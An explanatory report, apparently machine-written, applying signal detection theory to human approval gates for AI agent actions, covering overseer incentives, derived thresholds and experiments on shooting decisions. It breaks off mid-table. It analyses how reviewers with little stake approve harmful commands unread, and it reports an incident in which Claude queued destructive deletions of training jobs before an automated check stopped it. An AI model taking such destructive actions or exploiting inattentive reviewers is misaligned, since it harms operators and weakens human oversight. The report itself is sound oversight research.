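# How overseers' own risk exposure shifts the thresholds at which they approve AI actions

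## Approving an AI action as a detection decision

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a computer to complete a task. Suppose one is about to delete a folder. It stops and shows the command to a person, who approves or blocks it. If the person blocks it, the agent has to find another way to do the task. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval by default before it ran commands or modified files, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans now start with an automated check in place of the person. The manual prompts return if the check blocks the agent three times in a row or twenty times in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

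An approval gate is a point at which an AI system stops until a person, the overseer, approves or blocks its next action. Gates are one form of human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as deliberate human activity to monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. Some oversight is slow, such as retraining a system after months of poor results. Gates belong to what the paper calls real-time oversight, in which a person halts or overrides a single output before it does harm. The paper's definition also requires someone to assign overseers to the role and train them for it. Many people at approval gates have been neither assigned nor trained. A developer who installs a coding agent, for example, becomes its overseer just by being the one at the keyboard. This report calls such people overseers too, because they make the same decision.

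### Who pays for a wrong decision

An overseer can err by approving a harmful action or by blocking a harmless one. Either error harms someone, and the overseer's risk exposure is the share of that harm that falls on the overseer, whether as lost money, blame, liability or injury. This exposure varies considerably from one overseer to another.

A user who runs an agent on their own laptop is exposed to both errors. If they approve a command that deletes the wrong folder, they lose their work, and if they block a harmless command, they wait longer for the result. Some of the harm can still fall on other people. For example, a command that posts a customer list to a public website hurts the customers first.

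When an employee approves a harmful action, the employer bears most of the harm. Anthropic describes a case inside the company in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs its software) and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. The automated check stopped it. If an engineer had approved those commands instead, the company and the colleagues whose jobs were running would have borne the loss, and the engineer would have faced whatever blame followed. A needless block, by contrast, affects the engineer immediately by stalling their task.

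A hired reviewer may have almost nothing at stake. To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, and the one dangerous command in the session never ran, even if they approved it. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, so they may still have had some concern for their standing. A reviewer with a permanent job has more to lose if the employer traces errors back to individuals. If the employer pays by volume, each block that needs a written reason also costs the reviewer money.

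If an official approves an AI system's mistaken proposal to cut off a benefit payment, for example, the recipient loses money. If the official blocks a sound decision, the public bears the expense or the office's backlog grows. The official mainly risks being blamed, and only if someone notices the mistake. Physicians are in a similar position with their patients, but they also risk legal liability.

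Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those used in public administration and medicine. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) lists the article's main demands: overseers should understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust automated outputs too much), and be able to override or stop the system. The listed demands cover what overseers know and have the power to do, but not what they stand to lose.

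The two errors can also have a payoff asymmetry, meaning that one does much more total harm than the other, regardless of who bears it. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* points out that when software checks pills in a pharmacy, a false warning causes a minor disruption, while an overlooked error can result in a patient getting the wrong drug. Because the disruption falls on the pharmacist and the wrong drug harms the patient, the error that does more harm overall may well be the one that affects the pharmacist less.

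### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory is a way of analysing decisions people make on noisy evidence. It goes back to Gustav Fechner's 1860 work on how people judge weights, and in the 1950s psychologists extended it to yes/no questions such as whether a faint tone sounded.

An overseer judges how dangerous each command looks. Some harmless commands can look alarming, such as one that deletes temporary files, and some harmful commands look ordinary. Plotted by how dangerous they look, the two groups form overlapping bell-shaped curves, with the harmful group further to the right. Because the curves overlap, no rule sorts every command correctly. The overseer can only pick a point on the scale and block whatever looks more dangerous than that.

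The overseer's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The threshold, or criterion, is the point where the overseer starts blocking. In oversight, the signal is "harmful" and the yes-response is "block"; in combat, they are "enemy" and "fire". The four possible outcomes are as follows.

| Outcome | Oversight | Combat |
|---|---|---|
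| Hit | Blocking a harmful action | Firing on an enemy |
| Miss | Approving a harmful action | Failing to fire on an enemy |
| False alarm | Blocking a harmless action | Firing on a friend or a civilian |
| Correct rejection | Approving a harmless action | Holding fire on a friend or a civilian |

Two proportions are enough to calculate both quantities: the hit rate H, which is the share of harmful actions that the overseer blocks, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of harmless actions that the overseer blocks. If the curves are normal distributions of equal width, then

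d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations and c is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means a lenient overseer, who needs strong evidence of harm before blocking. A negative c means a strict one. (Much of the literature calls a person who readily answers yes "liberal". At an approval gate that is the strict overseer.) *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models in the overseer's seat, uses the same convention.

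The threshold can also be expressed as a likelihood ratio, β. The overseer blocks an action when the evidence is at least β times as likely if the action is harmful as if it is harmless. At the midpoint, β is 1. The best value depends on how common harmful actions are and how bad each of the two errors is. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the formula for this value to the checking of AI-assisted work.

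Simpler scores, such as the percentage of correct answers, mislead. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a memory test with 25 studied faces and 25 new ones. One participant recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but also mistakes half of the new ones for old. Their memories are equally good, with a d′ of 2.0 for both, although the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%. The second scores lower because they say "old" more readily. Their threshold is a full standard deviation to the left of the midpoint, where the evidence is about seven times more likely to come from a new face than from an old one.

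An approval rate is even less informative, because it doesn't take the right answers into account. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Suppose two overseers approve commands at that rate, and each receives 1,000 commands, of which 20 are harmful. The first reads every command and blocks 30, of which 10 are harmful. This overseer has a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of about 2%, which give a d′ of about 2 and a c of about 1. The second reads nothing and blocks 30 at random, which on average stops fewer than one harmful command and gives a d′ of zero and a c of about 1.9. The approval rate doesn't distinguish these overseers, and it can also change when the overseer does not. If 200 of the 1,000 commands were harmful, the first overseer would approve 88% with the same care and the same threshold.

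Telling which kind of overseer is approving actions requires knowing which actions were harmful and having enough of them, which is difficult because harm is rare. An overseer who has seen five harmful commands and missed them all has a hit rate of zero, for which z is infinite. The usual correction, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* explains, adds half a case to each count, which turns zero out of five into about 8%. This makes z finite, but the estimate still rests on only five cases.

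### The same scheme in combat

Before soldiers decide whether to fire, they have to decide whether a figure is friend, enemy or neutral, which militaries call combat identification. Signal detection theory fits this decision fairly well. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies it to autonomous weapons, treating a legitimate target as the signal and giving the human and the machine each a sensitivity and a threshold. The overseer and the AI system at an approval gate also each have a sensitivity and a threshold. The overseer sees only what the system proposes, so the share of proposals that are harmful depends partly on how well the system already avoids harmful actions.

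A soldier who answers yes to "is this an enemy?" fires, while an overseer who answers yes to "is this proposal harmful?" blocks the action. A low threshold for answering yes therefore makes a soldier trigger-happy but an overseer cautious. When an officer has to approve a strike that an AI system proposes, both questions apply, so the same error can have two labels. Approving a strike on a civilian is a miss in detecting harm and a false alarm in detecting an enemy.

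Combat is a useful comparison because a soldier's exposure to the two kinds of error is so unequal. A soldier who fails to fire on an enemy may be killed, whereas a false alarm kills someone else. Few people who approve software commands face nearly as much personal risk from either error, and physical danger may affect judgement in ways that financial loss does not.

### What the theory adds to the study of AI oversight

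Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied signal detection theory to AI oversight. They argue that oversight works only if people reliably detect errors, including unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Sensitivity is how well the overseer detects errors. Response bias, their term for where the threshold lies, is the tendency to report an error given the evidence the overseer perceives. They point out that someone must first choose a standard for unfairness, because people disagree about what is unfair. Judging harm at an approval gate involves a milder version of this problem. Whether deleting a folder is harmful depends on whether the user still wanted it, and without a settled answer, no one can tell a hit from a false alarm.

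They sort the influences on both quantities into features of the task, the system and the person. An overseer's stake could belong under the task (the consequences of a mistake) or the person (how much they care), but neither choice settles which quantity it would move. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, including Baum and Langer, come closer to discussing incentives in a related paper, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and "fitting intentions", meaning that the overseer must actually want to reduce the risk. Personal exposure could create that desire, but so could professional duty, and many people look after other people's property with care.

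General accounts of the theory are more definite that incentives can shift the threshold. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists them among its possible influences, and *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes the threshold as adjustable to the payoffs for hits and false alarms. This would suggest that people with no payoffs have little reason to treat misses and false alarms differently. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* offers a hint of this. Lay people did a simulated medical task with advice from an AI system, and in two of the experiments it made no difference which type of error the AI made. One possible explanation is that the participants, unlike physicians, did not weigh false positives and false negatives differently, but the experimenters did not test this.

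Sensitivity is harder to predict. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They had advice from an AI system whose accuracy fell in steps from 90% to zero. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%, and only six of them reported afterwards that they had noticed the system getting worse. No patient depended on their answers, and all participants had the same amount at stake, so the experiment cannot show whether a real patient would have made them listen more carefully. The percentage of correct answers also cannot distinguish lower sensitivity from a shifted threshold.

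The difference affects how a gate can be improved. An overseer who can tell harmful commands from harmless ones but leans towards approval will catch more harm with a stricter threshold, though they will also block some more harmless commands. If the overseer isn't reading the commands, a stricter threshold blocks harmful and harmless ones in equal proportion, and only closer attention would help. An overseer who bears none of the downside may set a different threshold, look less carefully, or both.

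## How the costs an overseer bears set the threshold

If an overseer wants to minimize the total loss from the two kinds of error over many decisions, signal detection theory gives one best threshold. The overseer's own exposure affects that threshold by changing how heavily they weigh each kind of error, since they may give little weight to an error that harms someone else.

### Deriving the threshold

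Let p be the base rate, the share of proposed actions that are harmful. C_M is the cost of a miss, or how much worse it is to approve a harmful action than to block it. C_F is the cost of a false alarm, or how much worse it is to block a harmless action than to approve it.

Before the overseer looks at a command, the odds that it is harmful are p to (1 − p). Its appearance changes those odds. If harmful commands look like this L times as often as harmless ones do, the odds of harm become L × p/(1 − p). Approving risks C_M and blocking risks C_F, so blocking is cheaper on average when

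L × [p/(1 − p)] × C_M > C_F

Solving for L gives the point at which the overseer should start to block:

β = [(1 − p)/p] × [C_F/C_M]

If one action in fifty is harmful, the first factor is 49. An overseer who thinks a miss and a false alarm are equally bad should then block an action only when the evidence is at least 49 times as likely if the action is harmful as if it is harmless. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, β drops to 0.49, and the overseer should block even when the evidence is twice as likely if the action is harmless as if it is harmful.

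Calculus gives the same result. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* treats the expected reward as a function of the threshold and sets its derivative to zero, which provides a benchmark for the choices of animals in an experiment. On a graph, this means scaling each bell curve by how common its group is and how much a correct answer is worth. The best threshold is where the scaled curves cross.

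*"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory* (Lynn and Barrett, 2014) gives a longer form of the formula, with a separate payoff for each of the four outcomes. C_M is then the payoff for a hit minus the payoff for a miss, so a bonus for catching a harmful action has the same effect on the best threshold as an equally large fine for missing one.

They also show how to turn β into a position on the scale:

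c = ln β / d′

The best β is the same for everyone who faces the same costs and base rate, but the best c also depends on how well the person can tell the two groups apart (d′). In one of Lynn and Barrett's examples, β is 4 throughout, but the best c is 0.7 for a person with a d′ of 2.0 and 1.2 for a person with a d′ of 1.1. They compare this to walking barefoot through a cluttered room, which people do more slowly in the dark even though the objects on the floor hurt no more to step on. An overseer who blocks a lot may therefore have a lot to lose from a miss, or may just find the commands hard to judge.

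### Adding the overseer's share

An overseer rarely bears the whole of either cost. If s_M is the share of a miss that falls on the overseer and s_F the share of a false alarm, the costs in the overseer's own sum are s_M × C_M and s_F × C_F. Putting these into the formula gives

β_private = β_social × (s_F/s_M)

where β_social is the threshold that keeps the total cost to everyone lowest.

Here, the best threshold depends only on the ratio of the two shares. A developer who bears both costs in full has the same best threshold as an employee who bears 5% of each. Increasing both shares in proportion therefore doesn't make an overseer stricter. Unequal shares move the threshold by ln(s_F/s_M)/d′ standard deviations.

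If the overseer bears some of the delay but none of the harm, β_private is infinite and the best private policy is to approve everything. If the overseer bears some of the harm but none of the delay, β_private is zero and the best private policy is to block everything. If the overseer bears neither, β_private is undefined, so the formula gives no threshold. The testers Anthropic hired to review commands that never ran were close to this position, so instructions, habit or pride in the work must have set their thresholds.

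All of this assumes that the overseer counts only their own losses. An overseer who also cares about other people's losses will act as if they bore a larger share of the total.

### A worked example

In a worked example, an overseer with a d′ of 2 reviews 1,000 proposed actions, of which 20 are harmful (p = 0.02). A needless block is a loss of 1 unit, and an approved harmful action is a loss of 100. The socially best β is 49 × 1/100 = 0.49. On a scale where the harmful curve peaks at +1 and the harmless curve at −1, this puts c at −0.36. The overseer blocks every action above that point, which means 91% of the harmful actions and 26% of the harmless ones. The approved harmful actions produce a loss of about 175 units and the needless blocks about 255, or 430 in all.

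The table compares this overseer with two who have lopsided stakes and with two blanket policies. The total cost is the sum of the costs to everyone.

| Overseer or policy | β | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of both costs | 0.49 | 91% | 26% | 430 |
| All of the delay, a twentieth of the harm | 9.8 | 44% | 1.6% | 1,130 |
| All of the harm, a tenth of the delay | 0.049 | 99% | 69% | 690 |
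| Approve everything | – | 0% | 0% | 2,000 |
| Block everything | – | 100% | 100% | 980 |

The overseer who bears a twentieth of the harm has the same skill and information as the first overseer, yet approves more than half of the harmful actions. This is better for everyone combined than approving every action, but worse than blocking every action. The overseer who bears all the harm blocks most of the agent's useful work. In this example, being too strict causes a smaller total loss than being too lenient. Even if the strict overseer bore only a twentieth of the delay, which would skew their incentives as far toward blocking as the lenient overseer's are skewed toward approving, the total loss would be about 790.

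The percentage of correct decisions is misleading here too. The lenient overseer is right about 97% of the time and the socially best one only 74%, but most of the latter's errors do little harm. An overseer who only wanted to be right as often as possible would treat the two kinds of error as equally bad, use a β of 49 and approve nearly everything.

The lenient overseer approves about 97.5% of all actions, close to the 97% that Claude Code users approve. This similarity is not evidence that those users have lopsided stakes, because if only 2 actions in 1,000 were harmful, the socially best β would rise to about 5, and an overseer using it would approve about 96% of actions.

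### Whether looking is worth the effort

Examining an action takes time, which the analysis so far has left out. An overseer can skip the examination and approve or block everything. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* describes a similar everyday choice, in which a commuter decides whether to cycle or drive. The commuter could go by what works out best on average, or look out of the window each morning for signs of rain. Looking is worthwhile only if it sometimes changes the decision and the improvement outweighs the effort of looking.

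The value of reviewing is therefore the cost of the best blanket policy minus the cost of deciding case by case. When everyone's costs are counted, the best blanket policy in the example is to block everything, which costs 980 units over 1,000 actions. Reviewing lowers the cost to 430, a saving of 0.55 units per action. The next table shows the same calculation with each overseer's own costs, again for 1,000 actions.

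| Overseer | Best blanket policy | Its cost to the overseer | Cost to the overseer with review | Value of reviewing, per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both costs in full | Block everything | 980 | 430 | 0.55 |
| A twentieth of both costs | Block everything | 49 | 21 | 0.03 |
| All of the delay, a twentieth of the harm | Approve everything | 100 | 71 | 0.03 |
| All of the harm, a tenth of the delay | Block everything | 98 | 80 | 0.02 |

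Suppose a needless block wastes five minutes of work. Reviewing a command is then worth up to 2 minutes and 45 seconds to everyone combined, but less than nine seconds to the overseer who bears all of the delay and a twentieth of the harm. If reading the command properly takes longer than that, this overseer does better by approving without reading, which raises the total cost from 1,130 to 2,000.

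The overseer with a twentieth of both costs has the socially best threshold and almost no reason to use it. Doubling both shares would leave β alone and double the value of reviewing, so the size of a stake affects how carefully the overseer looks even when it has no effect on where the threshold lies. A lopsided stake can weaken the incentive in either direction. The overseer who bears all the harm but little of the delay gains least of all from reading, because blocking everything is already cheap for them. (A real user who blocked everything would presumably just stop using the agent.)

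An overseer who skims the commands might have a d′ of 1 instead of 2. Counting everyone's costs, skimming with the best threshold saves 0.18 units per action compared with blocking everything, about a third of what careful reading saves. For an overseer who bears all of the delay and a twentieth of the harm, skimming is worth only 0.001 units per action, and there is only a weak reason to read closely. When this overseer skims, the evidence is so weak that their best threshold blocks only about 4% of the harmful actions, which is hardly different from approving everything.

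Safer agents make this problem worse. If harmful actions fell from 20 in 1,000 to 2, careful review would still save everyone combined 0.08 units per action, but it would save the overseer who bears a twentieth of the harm only 0.0005, or about a seventh of a second in the earlier terms.

### How far people follow the formula

People move their thresholds when the costs of errors change. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, cites numerous experiments showing this and suggests that blame also shifts the thresholds of intelligence analysts. Analysts who watch for terrorism learned that missing an attack brings far more blame than raising false alarms. Those who assess weapons programmes learned the opposite after the mistaken reports that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. If McClelland is right, blame has pushed terrorism analysts towards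 false alarms and weapons analysts towards missing real threats.

McClelland also points to two incidents in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 the crew of the USS Stark tracked an Iraqi jet but did not judge it hostile, and it fired two missiles into the ship, killing 37 sailors. Fourteen months later the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. McClelland thinks the first disaster probably made commanders more willing to risk a false alarm. This is plausible, but the commanders had reason to fear for their lives as well as their careers, and we cannot tell from two incidents whether the threshold for firing had shifted or the crew had too poor a view of the target to identify it.

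Laboratory experiments that measure how far people shift their thresholds usually find that they shift them too little. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, recruited 319 people online. On each trial, participants saw two squares for 300 milliseconds, one with 100 dots and the other with 85, and said which had more. In some blocks, correct answers earned three points on one side and one point on the other. Errors lost no points, and the points counted towards a cash bonus. In other blocks, all correct answers earned the same, but a cue indicated that one side was three times as likely to be right.

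The formula gives a β of 3 in favour of the marked side for both cues. With unequal rewards, participants' median threshold was between 0.19 and 0.30 standard deviations from the midpoint. The best position was about 0.7, so they made about a third of the adjustment that would have earned them the most. With unequal likelihoods, the median threshold was between 0.55 and 0.75 and the best position was between 0.76 and 0.95, so they made about three quarters of the best adjustment.

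One explanation is that people like to be right. Leaning towards the more likely answer increases both rewards and accuracy, but leaning towards an answer only because it is better rewarded produces more errors. Lynn and Barrett found this conflict when people earned points for judging whether faces were angry over 178 trials. In a group of 67, missing an angry face was the more heavily penalized error, and those who said "angry" more readily earned more points but were less accurate. In a second group of 75, angry faces were rare, and those who said "angry" less readily earned more points and were more accurate.

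Maddox and Bohil tested the explanation by showing some participants what an ideal decision-maker would have earned, instead of the usual feedback based on the objectively correct answer. This improved thresholds when the payoffs were unequal but not when the base rates were unequal, as one would expect if a wish to be accurate had been holding people back. From their models, they also inferred that participants who saw the ideal earnings put less weight on accuracy.

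People are also reluctant to stop using their own judgement, even when it is nearly worthless. Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015), in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, had students memorise 70 computer-generated figures that looked so alike that recognising them later was almost impossible (d′ was about 0.15). In one task, each correct answer earned 10 cents. In half the blocks, failing to recognise an old figure cost 20 cents while mistaking a new one for old cost nothing, and in the other half the penalties were reversed. With evidence this poor, the best policy was to always give the answer that carried no penalty if wrong, and each departure from it lost the student about 10 cents on average.

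Students still made the costly error on 28% to 33% of the occasions when they could have made it. Telling them the result after each answer reduced this to between 19% and 24%. Kantner and colleagues doubt that many students would have given up so much money to vary their answers out of boredom. They think people rely too heavily on whatever evidence they have. In a further experiment they left out the memorising, and costly errors fell only modestly. They report that Healy and Kubovy had earlier found much the same after showing people lines of dashes instead of items to memorise.

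The same experiments compared monetary penalties with a story in which students imagined a security patrol. They were told to avoid at all costs missing a dangerous person or, in other blocks, harming an innocent one, and their answers did not affect their earnings. Without feedback, the threshold moved by 0.95 standard deviations between the two kinds of penalty and by 0.90 between the two kinds of patrol. With feedback, it moved by 1.61 and 0.99. A personal stake therefore shifted the threshold only slightly more than a vivid instruction did until people could see what each mistake cost them.

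This suggests that the formula overstates the problem in one respect for an overseer with no share in the harm. Such a person would probably still block a command that looked alarming enough, because people seldom ignore what is in front of them. However, the students had to see every figure, so these experiments do not test whether people keep looking when looking takes effort.

Shifting a threshold can also lower measured sensitivity (d′). Zheng and colleagues found that d′ fell when a cue pulled participants' thresholds away from the midpoint. Unequal rewards moved thresholds less and lowered d′ less. In their model, a threshold away from the midpoint varies from trial to trial. If this also happens at approval gates, an overseer with more at stake in one kind of error than the other might show a somewhat lower d′ while reading every command as carefully as before.

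Because people adjust too little to payoffs, a lopsided stake would distort their decisions less than the formula predicts, but even an overseer who bears both costs in full could be too lenient. The best threshold moves towards approval when harm is rare and towards blocking when a miss is costly, and people adjust more fully for the rarity than for the cost. Suppose overseers in the worked example made three quarters of the adjustment for the base rate and a third of the adjustment for the costs. One who bore both costs in full would use a β of about 4 when the best is 0.49, block 62% of the harmful actions, and cause a total cost of about 800.

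On the same assumptions, an overseer who bore all of the delay and a twentieth of the harm would use a β of about 11, at a total cost of about 1,170. Making this overseer bear all of the harm would move the threshold by half a standard deviation, rather than the one and a half that the formula gives, but would still remove almost a third of the total cost. These figures are rough because they extrapolate from ratios of three to one to a ratio of a hundred to one, and because Zheng and colleagues told participants the likelihoods, which an overseer has to learn from experience. Their participants also could lose only a few points, a much smaller threat than experiments on shooting decisions try to create.

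## Experiments on shooting decisions under personal danger

Police officers, like soldiers, are in more danger from a miss than from a false alarm, so the formula for β predicts that they should shoot readily. But danger also causes fear, which might make people shoot more readily regardless of the consequences of either error.

A few experiments have exposed people to mild pain while they decided whether to shoot. To distinguish the effect of fear from the effect of minding one error more than before, we need to know which errors led to pain. If only misses did, the formula predicts a lower threshold. If misses and false alarms were equally painful, and participants minded them equally to begin with, they would still mind them equally, so a lower threshold must have another cause.

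### Pain from armed suspects only

Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012), in *Shoot or don't shoot?*, had 36 police officers respond to video suspects who appeared suddenly and either drew a gun and fired or surrendered with empty hands. Each officer faced a "shoot-back cannon" that was on for 48 trials and off for another 48. According to *The Anxiety Bias*, a newsletter article summarising the experiment, the cannon fired 15-millimetre plastic projectiles at the officers' legs on trials in which the suspect had a gun, so shooting a surrendering suspect brought no pain. Each officer took between five and seven hits.

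Officers shot about 18% of surrendering suspects with the cannon on and about 12% with it off. If surrendering suspects looked no more dangerous with the cannon on, the officers' threshold for firing fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Officers also shot armed suspects slightly sooner, after 467 milliseconds instead of 493, and their aim got worse.

The formula predicts a lower threshold if a fast shot could keep the officer from being hit, or if officers believed it could. If the cannon fired regardless of what they did, the pain was not a consequence of missing, and fear would be the better explanation. A fall in sensitivity is also hard to rule out. Officers were already good at shooting armed suspects, so their hit rate had little room to rise along with their false alarms.

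Nieuwenhuys and colleagues think that anxious officers acted more on an expectation of threat than on what they saw. Twenty of the officers wore eye trackers, which showed almost no change in where they looked or for how long. Officers shot at surrendering suspects about 100 milliseconds sooner than they correctly shot at armed ones, which suggests that they fired before they could see whether there was a gun. Many officers reported that, with the cannon on, the first sight of a suspect was often enough to make them shoot.

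This evidence does not clearly separate fear from a calm judgment that waiting is too risky, because an officer who made that judgment would also look in the same places and fire on less evidence. The wrongful shots were also about 100 milliseconds faster when the cannon was off, so fear of the cannon cannot explain that difference.

### Pain from both kinds of error

Hashemi, Gladwin and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, tested 22 civilians and 54 Dutch police recruits in a brain scanner. On each trial, one of two opponents appeared and, after a delay of up to six and a half seconds, drew either a gun or a mobile phone. Participants pressed a button to shoot. If they shot too late, too early or when the opponent had drawn a phone, they got an electric shock with one opponent and only visual feedback with the other.

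Under threat of shock, police recruits and civilians both shot armed opponents faster and more often. The recruits also shot more of the opponents who had drawn phones (p = 0.008), but the civilians did not (p = 0.51). Only the recruits' results look clearly like a lower threshold for shooting, because the civilians' pattern could instead reflect better discrimination between guns and phones. However, Hashemi and colleagues did not expect the groups to differ and did not compare them directly. With only 22 civilians, they could easily have missed an increase in that group's wrongful shots, so the results do not establish that police training made the recruits readier to fire.

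The recruits received the same shock for a late shot as for a wrongful one, so their behaviour suggests that threat itself makes people more ready to fire. But the consequences of these errors could still explain their behaviour in two ways.

An algorithm adjusted the time participants had to respond, about half a second, so that they would be shot on about half of the trials. Most shocks must have come from shooting too late, because participants seldom shot an opponent who had drawn a phone. The limit was based on each participant's median reaction time, so responding slightly faster would have prevented many shocks while causing a few more wrongful shots. Someone who only wanted to avoid shocks would therefore have sped up too.

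Participants may also have minded the two errors unequally before the shocks. Suppose a recruit thought shooting an unarmed man was twice as bad as being too slow, giving the errors weights of 2 and 1. If a shock adds 3 to each, the weights become 5 and 4. The ratio drops from 2 to 1.25, which lowers the best threshold for firing even though both errors bring the same shock.

In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024) also punished both kinds of error but found no shift in the threshold for shooting. In virtual reality, 79 male soldiers had to shoot enemies and let friends pass as figures in camouflage walked towards them. The experimenters blended the two sides' camouflage patterns so that some figures were hard to identify. In one session, a belt around the soldier's torso shocked him whenever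 he failed to shoot an enemy or shot a friend. In the other, the belt vibrated instead.

Under threat of shock, soldiers made their decisions when the figures were slightly farther away, and their average confidence fell from 3.8 to 3.3 on a five-point scale. Neither their threshold nor their sensitivity changed significantly. When the camouflage was clear, they shot 12% of friends under threat and 11% without it. When the camouflage was unclear, they shot 27% under threat and 29% without it.

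The cost ratio stayed the same, and so did the threshold, as the formula predicts. But this is weak support for the formula, because the soldiers may not have been frightened. They chose how strong a shock they could tolerate, and the experimenters then set the belt one level lower. Their hearts beat faster under threat of shock (about 90 beats per minute, compared with 83), but they did not report more anxiety. Each session also had only 15 shooting decisions, too few to measure one soldier's threshold with any precision.

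The soldiers' d′ was somewhat higher under threat of shock (1.4 versus 1.1), but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.064). If it is real, it would fit the idea that people look more carefully when they have more at stake, whichever error they make.

### Fear, speed and failures to stop

None of these three experiments punished false alarms alone, which would separate the effect of fear from the effect of penalties for errors. Participants would shoot less often if the penalties set their threshold, and more often if fear makes people more willing to shoot.

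Some experiments approximate personal danger with shocks that participants cannot predict or prevent. Cantelon and colleagues describe several in which people had to respond to most items and hold back on a few. The threat of shocks made them better at holding back, so fear doesn't always make people readier to act.

In earlier shooting experiments cited in the same paper, the threat of shock did increase false alarms. In one, many participants said they had shot at every target because they thought this made them less likely to be "shot". This sounds more like a deliberate response to the penalties than like panic. However, some of these experiments compared shocks with no feedback at all, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from pain and how much from being told about each mistake.

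Another explanation is that threat mainly makes people act faster, which leads to more mistakes. In *Effects of anxiety on handgun shooting behavior of police officers* (2010), seven officers did a shooting exercise against an opponent who sometimes shot back with coloured soap cartridges. They acted faster and shot less accurately against this opponent than against one who posed no threat.

*Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior* describes an experiment in which a suspect approached officers with either a plastic knife or an electric one. Officers fired earlier when the knife was electric, but the type of knife made no difference when they only said at what point they would shoot. This suggests that the threat changed how soon they acted more than how they judged the situation.

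Measurements of the body also suggest that threat prepares people to act. Participants in Hashemi and colleagues' experiments had slower heartbeats while they waited for the opponent to draw. Recruits who repeated the task on a balance platform swayed less, and both effects were stronger under threat. The researchers interpret this as freezing, which in animals often comes before fight or flight. Participants with more activity in a part of the midbrain linked to freezing shot armed opponents faster but did not make more errors. Freezing may therefore speed people up without making them more likely to shoot the wrong person.

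People can also shoot because they fail to stop themselves in time. In *Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task*, Wilson, Head and Helton (2013) had 13 students and other adults with little firearms experience stand in a hallway with a laser gun. Every four seconds, a research assistant stepped into a doorway at the far end, wearing a cap forwards to play a friend or backwards to play an enemy. The assistant aimed a gun at the participant in both roles, but nobody got hurt.

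Participants shot 33% of the friends when 89% of the appearances were enemies, but 1% when 11% were enemies. In a further experiment with seven participants and three proportions of enemies, friendly-fire errors were again most common when enemies were most common.

The formula predicts a shift in this direction. If the two errors are equally bad, β should be about 8 when 11% of the figures are enemies and about one eighth when 89% are. But a change in threshold does not seem to be the whole explanation, because it should have left d′ unchanged. Participants missed about 1% of the enemies in both conditions, so the average rates give a d′ of about 4.7 when enemies were rare and 2.8 when they were common. Estimates from such extreme rates are rough.

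Wilson and colleagues suggest that firing had become a habit that participants could not always stop in time. Participants who shot enemies faster also tended to shoot more friends (r = −0.64). At an approval gate, the habit is usually to approve, so the same problem would lead overseers to approve actions they could have recognised as harmful.

### Points instead of pain

Experimenters can also raise the penalty for a miss without hurting anyone, as Correll, Park and colleagues (2002) did with points in *The Police Officer's Dilemma*. Students saw photographs of men holding either a gun or a harmless object, such as a wallet or a phone, and had less than a second to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Half of the men were armed. Shooting an armed man earned 10 points, and failing to shoot him (a miss) lost 40. Holding fire on an unarmed man earned 5 points, and shooting him lost 20. The researchers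 gave a miss the largest penalty because on the street it could get an officer killed.

The cost of a miss is the difference between gaining 10 and losing 40, or 50 points. The cost of a false alarm is the difference between gaining 5 and losing 20, or 25 points. With equal numbers of armed and unarmed men,

β = (0.5/0.5) × (25/50) = 0.5

Correll and colleagues note that the scoring favours shooting. A participant who always shot would lose an average of 5 points per trial, and one who never shot would lose 17.5. To earn the most points, participants should shoot even when the evidence is up to twice as likely if the man is unarmed as if he is armed.

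Correll, Park and colleagues (2007), in *Across the Thin Blue Line*, used the same points with 237 police officers and 127 civilians. The table shows each group's actual c and its best c, which is ln 0.5 divided by d′. A negative c means a lean towards shooting. The figures are averages across Black and White targets.

| Participants | d′ | Best c | Actual c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, prizes for high scores (2002) | 3.3 | −0.21 | −0.13 |
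| Students, one cent per point (2002) | 2.5 | −0.28 | −0.11 |
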